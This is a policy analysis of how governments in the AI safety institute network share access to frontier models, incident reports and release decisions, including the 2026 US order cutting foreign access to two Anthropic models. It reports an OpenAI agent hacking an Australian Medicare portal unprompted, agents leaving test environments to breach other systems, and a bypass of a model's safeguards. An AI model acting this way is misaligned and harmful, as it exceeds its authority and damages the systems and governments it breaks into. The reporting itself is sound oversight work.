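The closest partnership in the Network, between the US and UK institutes, began with a memorandum in the spring of 2024. The two institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*.

On 19 November 2024, UK AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it had carried out with US AISI before the model's release. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the findings were published. In December the two institutes published a similar joint report on OpenAI's o1. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development.

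These two tests are the closest that Network members are known to have come to jointly reviewing an unreleased product. They involved only two governments, both of which already had a relationship with the developer.

In 2025, more of the public record came from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how the two institutes had helped them find and fix weaknesses. These accounts are useful, but the developer chooses what goes into them, so other governments learn only what the company is willing to publish.

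In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading US models. This shows that the institutes' working relationship survived the change of US administration and the renaming of both institutes. But a Chinese model is a politically easy subject, because neither government risks embarrassing a domestic company. Their last joint report on an American model before its release appears to be the one on o1.

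UK AISI now seems to rely mainly on its own ties with developers for access to American models. It evaluated Mythos in April 2026 and later tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5.2 before their launches. This lets Britain assess the models without relying on CAISI to share information, but only while the companies cooperate and the US government continues to let them.

### What Britain and Canada have promised each other

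Britain has agreements with other institutes too. It announced one with Canada in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London. The official statement, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), contains both firm commitments and ideas that the two governments will only explore.

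| Area | Promised | Only to be explored |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Work on compatible security standards and choose priorities for common international ones | |
| Information | Better sharing arrangements, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports; lessons on resilience at home | |
| Technical work | Regular exchanges on capabilities, emerging risks, test methods and good practice | Staff exchanges; coordinated evaluations |

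Even the promises are fairly loose. The governments did not say how often "regular" exchanges will take place or which findings they must share. Neither promised to give the other access to a model, or to warn it before a decision about a model's release or foreign users.

Coordinated evaluations would be the most valuable item for Canada, but they are among the items the two sides will only explore. Britain and the United States planned a joint test in their first memorandum. The caution may be partly because a joint test of an unreleased model also requires the agreement of the developer, which is not a party to the partnership.

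The most concrete new element is the use of the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members already have secure networks, vetted staff and rules for handling each other's secrets, so Britain could send Canada a sensitive finding without inventing a new procedure. But six of the Network's ten members are outside Five Eyes: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If the most serious findings are shared through Five Eyes, most of the Network won't see them.

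Britain's May 2026 memorandum with Australia follows a similar pattern. The two institutes are to share information and research and develop good practice in testing, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. The memorandum allows staff exchanges but, again, does not arrange them.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

The EU belongs to the Network and has the strongest AI law of any member, but in spring 2026 it had no arrangement for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had released a preview to a small group of mainly US companies so they could fix software flaws before a wider launch. By May the European Commission had been asking for access for weeks without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

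OpenAI, by contrast, offered ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, a model with strong hacking abilities, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses, together with security briefings. The law and the EU's Network membership were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the companies' choices.

Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, told European lawmakers that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, she noted that the company would come under her office's jurisdiction once the enforcement powers began on 2 August. Until then, she could appeal only to the voluntary code of practice that Anthropic had signed.

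In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to meet Anthropic. The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cites a person familiar with the plans as saying that any decision to give the EU access would probably need the US government's approval too. At that point, the Commission was negotiating only with Anthropic.

Around 1 June, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Mythos before its wider release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to settle the conditions. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about a framework for secure access on the European side.

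While they were talking, the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that in mid-June the EU was still seeking access to Mythos and no European bank had it. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

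On 10 September, a European Commission spokesman announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received the same model three months earlier. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) adds that ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

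Access came less than six weeks after the new legal powers took effect, and those powers may be part of the reason. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began, and what the US government would allow may have mattered more in between. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with the company.

A standing agreement like Britain's would probably have helped the EU in April and May, when UK AISI could test Mythos and the AI Office could not. It is much less clear that one would have helped in June, because a contract with an American developer can't override an order from the American government.

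When the EU finally received access, ENISA got a model that other organisations had been using since June. This access is useful for finding flaws in European systems, but unlike pre-deployment testing, it came too late to influence the launch. The AI Office represents the EU in the Network, yet the model went to ENISA, so membership of the Network doesn't seem to have brought access by itself.

*Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) describes the offer to ENISA as the first expansion of access to Mythos outside the United States and Britain, so Japan, Canada, Australia and the network's other members had no access before June. In the same week as the offer, Anthropic extended the programme to another 150 companies in 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Giving a company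 access doesn't help its country's institute much, however, because a bank that uses Mythos to check its own software has no reason to evaluate the model for the government. It is not publicly clear whether Japan's institute has since tested Mythos.

### The Medicare breach

Governments also need to hear about incidents, meaning cases where a model has already done something harmful or unauthorised. Australia learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, nearly three months earlier.

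Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach in fairly exact detail from documents that the government tabled in parliament in November. Somebody had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

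| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody in government, as the email goes unread |
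| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 14–15 September | The team investigates and confirms the weakness | Technology executives at the agency |
| About 19 September | The news leaves the agency | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | Officials, now confident of what the agent had done |
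| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

Albanese initially dated the breach to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The tabled documents put it in June, as does Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government described the data as not particularly sensitive. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been affected.

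The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard of the breach about 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, and at least 29 more passed between the company's internal record and its email. The last nine days passed within the Australian government.

Most of the public anger was about the middle period, understandably, since OpenAI knew and said nothing. If the law had required a report within three days of discovery, Canberra would have heard at least 26 days sooner, but still as much as eight weeks after the breach. To shorten the first and longest delay, a developer would have to monitor its agents closely while they run. OpenAI found this incident only in a retrospective review of billions of runs.

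The wording and delivery of the notice also caused problems. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" that its model had identified and sent the message to an inbox for tips from the public. Services Australia treated it much like any other report of a software flaw. Unusually, though, an AI agent had broken in without anyone asking it to, and officials outside the technical team needed to know that quickly.

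The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, similarly calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that government procedures built for malicious hackers did not fit this kind of incident, and that uncertainty about how new the incident was kept agencies from considering its wider consequences early.

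OpenAI admitted to an Australian inquiry in October that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). Of another incident, the company had said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour by models (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). That is a fair description of the industry, but a company doesn't need a standard to notify a government that its agent has broken into a government server.

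Australia now intends to set its own rules. In November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting them created no new duty and set no start date. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government also plans to create a safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. Legislation could follow in 2027.

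The Network seems to have played no part in any of this. Australia's institute was among the last official bodies to learn of the breach, and it found out from within its own government. Britain's memorandum with Australia covers insights and research but, as publicly described, doesn't oblige either side to tell the other about incidents. If another institute had learned of the breach from OpenAI in August, no known agreement would have required it to tell Australia.

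Institutes can cause incidents themselves, as UK AISI did with its hacking tests of Mythos 5. When it disclosed the case in August, it also reported unauthorised actions by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Cai in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. The disclosure gave other governments a general warning that such agents could leave their test environments, but Services Australia could not have learned from it which server to check. An institute that tests models with weakened safeguards may one day have to tell a foreign government that one of its tests has breached that government's systems.

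### How many governments should know

Secrecy is one good reason to keep the most sensitive exchanges among two or three governments. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4% with two recipients and about 18% with ten.

A developer may show an institute less if it expects nine other governments to see the results. Automatic sharing across the Network could therefore leave every member with less to share, including those that have good access now.

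Small groups are also quicker. Three institutes finished the Network's pilot in about two months, while nine took about four months to finish the exercise on agents. The tests were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but a few weeks can matter a great deal when a launch is close.

One argument for wider sharing is that countries already share the risks. A model that can break into a common operating system is as dangerous to a hospital in Osaka or Lyon as to one in Manchester. Yet in April 2026 Britain could test such a model, while France and Japan, which were similarly exposed, could not. Members may also lose interest in the Network if they help with translations while a few others see the important models.

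More testers would also find more problems, at least where the teams differ. Neither the American nor the British institute is well placed to find weaknesses like those the multilingual exercise found in Japanese and Korean.

On balance, it makes sense to share the models themselves and working attack methods only within a small circle. It is much harder to justify restricting conclusions in the same way. UK AISI could tell the other nine members that a coming model is unusually good at exploiting a certain kind of software, and advise them to update it, without revealing how the model does so. They would have to take the warning on trust, since they couldn't see the logs, but that is tolerable because a false alarm would only lead to some unnecessary patching. They should be slower to accept an unexplained assurance that a model is safe.

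Incidents call for a different rule, because the country whose systems an agent has entered needs the details whether or not it belongs to an inner circle of allies, and there is little reason to withhold them. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox, even though it belongs to the Network and Five Eyes and had a recent memorandum with Britain.

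## Who decides on release and foreign access

Each government in the Network uses its own test findings, and whatever its partners share, to make decisions under its own laws. In the United States, several departments take part in those decisions, and in the EU, the European Commission has the main powers. In most other countries, the developer still decides alone on release and foreign access.

None of these routes is known to require telling partner governments about a planned release or access decision before it takes effect.

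| Route | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast | Prior notice to partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preview | A developer offers a model with strong hacking abilities | The NSA director decides whether it is covered; formally, the developer decides on release | Up to 30 days | None in the order; the detailed framework is secret |
| Company-specific export letter | The Commerce Department sees a security risk | Commerce Department | Can be immediate | Not required |
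| Published export rule | The Commerce Department wants to control a type of technology | Commerce Department, with others | Often months, sometimes immediate | Not required, but anyone can read the rule |
| White House Accord | A company signs up | The company, with an outside auditor | First dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | None in the published commitments |
| EU AI Act | A suspected breach or systemic risk | European Commission | No deadline for an evaluation | Not required |
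| UK, Japan, Canada | No dedicated power over frontier models | The developer | Not applicable | Not required |

### The American preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could hack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

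The 30 days end with the planned release to those partners. The public launch may come later, although news reports often describe the period as the last 30 days before it.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers after consulting other officials, including the White House's cyber and science advisers. The threshold is classified and depends on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Read literally, the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

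The order does not mention CAISI, the US body that allied institutes know best. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, advises on the design of the arrangement, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST about a particular model. CAISI does not make this decision, though it may well supply some of the evidence.

The order does not let the government stop a launch, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A May draft asked developers for at least 90 days of access, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

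### The framework nobody has published

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. They discussed it at the White House on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Outsiders know its contents mainly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

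According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, suggests that this could restrict a developer's own use of its unreleased model. That would be a significant change, because companies often use new models internally long before releasing them. Nolan also reports that the government wants models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers would then see nearly the final product, but they would find serious problems late, when fixing them is expensive.

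The framework leaves out open-weight models, but officials told companies they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Even if extended, the framework would probably not reach the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework relies on companies wanting the US government's favor, which Chinese developers don't care about.

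The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when a model causes real harm before its release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). An ally in Australia's position after the Medicare breach would have no such process to rely on.

It is unclear whom an ally should contact in the US government. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together.

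The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Protect Democracy had also asked for documents naming the trusted partners and for the framework's legal basis.

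The most important open question for allies is whether a developer in the scheme may show the same model to a foreign government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unanswered in mid-October. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, apparently after the framework was complete, so an outright ban seems unlikely. But the United States might have made an exception for Britain or approved that one case, and it isn't known whether Anthropic had submitted the model under the framework. The order places confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access, so US officials might not be free to pass a model on to an ally.

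### The early-access list

The US early-access list consists of trusted partners. It is separate from the G7 trusted-partner proposal, which would exempt chosen countries or companies from US limits on foreign access. Companies on the list can fix flaws in their own systems first, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Places are in great demand. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes how unclear the programme was to companies.

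Even before the framework was finished, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed how such a list can affect a release decision. On 26 June, OpenAI launched the model only as a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed course at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which adds that officials had to approve the partners one by one. The government cleared a broad launch around 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead the next day.

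OpenAI's customers therefore waited 13 days longer than the company had intended. A foreign institute that had planned its tests around the launch date would also have had to adjust, and no agreement entitled it to an explanation.

### How an export letter works

A developer can in principle say no under the preview, but not under export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department usually does this through a published rule, but it can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a licence.

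The process has four main steps:

1. Officials conclude that a product, destination or type of user poses an unacceptable risk.
2. They notify the company. Several of the regulations even allow them to do this by word of mouth and follow up in writing within two working days.
3. The company must stop the exports in question until it has a licence, and it risks civil or criminal penalties if it carries on.
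4. It can apply for a licence, which the Commerce Department reviews with other departments. The normal limit for a decision, or for referring the case to the president, is 90 days.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A letter can therefore affect a company's own foreign employees, as the June 2026 letter that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did.

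A published rule applies to every company that sells the same technology, while a letter can restrict one company but not its closest competitor. Allies can read a rule in the Federal Register, but the public usually learns of a letter only if the company discloses it. In August 2022, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia told investors that it had received a letter restricting sales of its best AI chips to China and Russia. A general rule on such chips followed about six weeks after the letter.

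The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have extended export controls to model weights, the trained parameters of a model, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Most of its requirements were not due to apply until May, so foreign governments had months to study which countries it favoured and to object. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before that date. But publication doesn't guarantee allies a warning, because export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public and some take effect on the day they appear.

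Export law also fits awkwardly with a model that runs on American servers, because a foreign customer receives text or code, not the model itself. Just Security calls the control of such outputs a largely unaddressed problem. If the law covers only the weights, a letter barring foreigners from using a chatbot has a weaker legal basis than one barring a company from sending the weights abroad.

A company has few ways to challenge this in court, because the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. The company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials exceeded their powers. An allied government whose citizens lose access has no role in the process, though it can complain through diplomatic channels.

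### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

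The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The controls are partly meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

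Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish. A company could meet every December deadline without anyone having audited a model. The published commitments also don't make a launch depend on the auditor's verdict or give foreign institutes a right to see it. The audits could be useful to allies if the companies shared them, because an auditor inside the company may see problems that an outside tester with a few weeks' access would miss.

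### What the European Commission can do

The EU's powers come from a published law, the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts (Article 92). It can do so under Article 92 when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

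If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the company to comply with the law, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

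The Commission may soon use these powers against American companies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the outcome of the investigations could depend on whether an incident belongs to that stage or shows a risk in a product that Europeans already use.

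A European decision could surprise the US government, as an American one surprised Europe. The act does not require the Commission to warn the US government before restricting an American model. It does allow the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements, so the Commission could give a warning if it had such an agreement with the United States.

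A European surprise would be less serious than an American one. The European procedure has several stages and gives the company time to answer and to tell its own government what is happening, while an American letter can take effect within hours. Washington has already had one warning, from a press report. A European restriction would also apply only in the EU, although a company might prefer to change its model everywhere to avoid maintaining a separate European version.

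### Britain, Japan and Canada

The British, Canadian and Japanese governments have few ways to compel a developer. UK AISI can't delay a launch or order a company to keep serving British users. A Canadian bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that lets the government investigate serious cases and issue guidance but includes no fines.

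All three can use more general laws. For example, their privacy regulators can investigate how a model handles personal data, and their competition authorities can examine how a company treats customers. These powers might affect a product after launch, but they were not designed to find out whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

Allied governments also have their own export controls, but these matter less because most leading models are American. Britain is a partial exception, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and British export law applies to technology that leaves the country. In principle, Britain could extend its controls to frontier models and limit what DeepMind sends abroad. But this would risk driving the work overseas, and it would be complicated because DeepMind's parent company is in California.

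### Reasons for secrecy and national control

The administration has not fully explained why the framework is secret. In its formal answer to Protect Democracy, it cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations and legal advice.

Keeping the threshold secret has some advantages. If developers knew which hacking tests the NSA uses, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. The test questions might also reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about. Canada's institute gives similar reasons for keeping dangerous test questions private.

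Supporters of national control add that companies are badly placed to judge risks to a whole country. Leicht's *Locked Down* lists questions that security officials can fairly ask about any open launch: whether competitors will copy the model by training on its answers, whether somebody will get around its safeguards, and whether thieves will steal it from a poorly protected data centre. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls on Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The government with access to the company's staff and computers, and to secret intelligence, can also act fastest in an emergency.

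These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret and to let one government act first in an emergency, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. Without revealing any test questions, the White House could publish who decides, how long a review lasts, how a company can appeal and whether allies may see the model. The companies at the August meeting already know at least some of this.

### Objections from allies, small developers and lawyers

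Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted at the outset that US allies would be left guessing. The British defence think tank RUSI accepts that governments may need early access to models, but objects to criteria that outsiders cannot see. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the classified American threshold with the EU's published legal powers. RUSI also expects sudden cut-offs in access to strengthen calls in Europe for home-grown models and to make poorer countries more reliant on open models, many of them Chinese.

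The legal publication Lawfare makes a similar point with figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The figures show that many customers already have an alternative if access to American models becomes unreliable, which weakens the case for a cut-off meant to keep advanced AI out of foreign hands. They don't show that access decisions drove customers away, because the rise began long before the June letter and Chinese models are also cheap.

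Smaller developers complain mostly about unequal information. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not seen. A competitor that knows what reviewers want can prepare for months. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that secrecy therefore favours large companies. Open-weight developers save time and money by avoiding the review, but Nolan found some of them worried that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

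In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The critics include people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Nolan quotes both ARI, which wants enforceable federal rules, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who sees a "de facto licensing regime" forming in secret.

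Whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice depends on what happens when a company refuses. The order disclaims any licensing power, but the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed it, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch. The Center for American Progress regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat behind OpenAI's agreement. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk. The timing supports this view, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate. No company is publicly known to have declined a preview and launched anyway, so outsiders have not seen what would happen.

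Legal scholars are more concerned about the limits on official power. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. On the June letter, Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it (summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

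Most of these critics do not deny that a government may sometimes have to stop a model. The Center for American Progress would have Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The foreign policy site War on the Rocks goes further and calls for the kind of formal oversight body that the order ruled out.

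Such reforms would mainly protect American companies and strengthen Congress. Public criteria would help allies predict which models the US government might restrict. But the government could satisfy a disclosure rule on the day a restriction takes effect, and a US court would have no obvious reason to ask whether Canada or Japan had been told.

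## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest models, which the company had launched three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

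### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with filters that passed risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards against hacking and went only to members of Project Glasswing.

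On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on a call about something else that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies also called the government that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

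Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access by about 10 pm, which was 3 am on Saturday in London, 4 am in Paris and 11 am in Tokyo.

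On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced this the same day, and Lutnick confirmed it on X (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

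| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies, once Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The general public | The same US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

### Why a limit on foreigners shut out Americans

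The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. The company would have had to know the citizenship of every user, including its own employees.

Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities, and the order took effect at once. Many people also reached the model through other companies' software, so Anthropic might know that a customer was an American bank but not which of the bank's employees had typed a question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that an internal tool or automated agent might unintentionally send a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have built a nationality check for some customers.

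In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick avoided this problem by approving organisations together with their foreign employees, and he also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. If he had done this on 12 June, the listed American organisations could have kept working. The result was odd for allies, because a Japanese engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again while the Japanese government could not.

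SC Media UK reported that Fable 5 came back with a system for verifying nationality. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention such a system, and there was no longer an order for it to enforce once the department had lifted the controls.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is informed" letter. Lawyers doubt that its legal basis was sound. The Harvard Law Review cites recent rules that suggest merely letting a foreigner use Fable 5 does not count as releasing the technology. No court settled the question before the Commerce Department withdrew the order.

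### The government's reasons

In the letter, Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not justify the need for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published by Dawn from Reuters, which also saw the letter, says that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both reports can be true if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence that it was imminent.

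Officials were more specific with reporters. One said the department acted because another company had reported a way around the safeguards and Anthropic would not pause the release. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* adds that the official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relates this account and a more alarming one from Semafor, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said the White House had never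 raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

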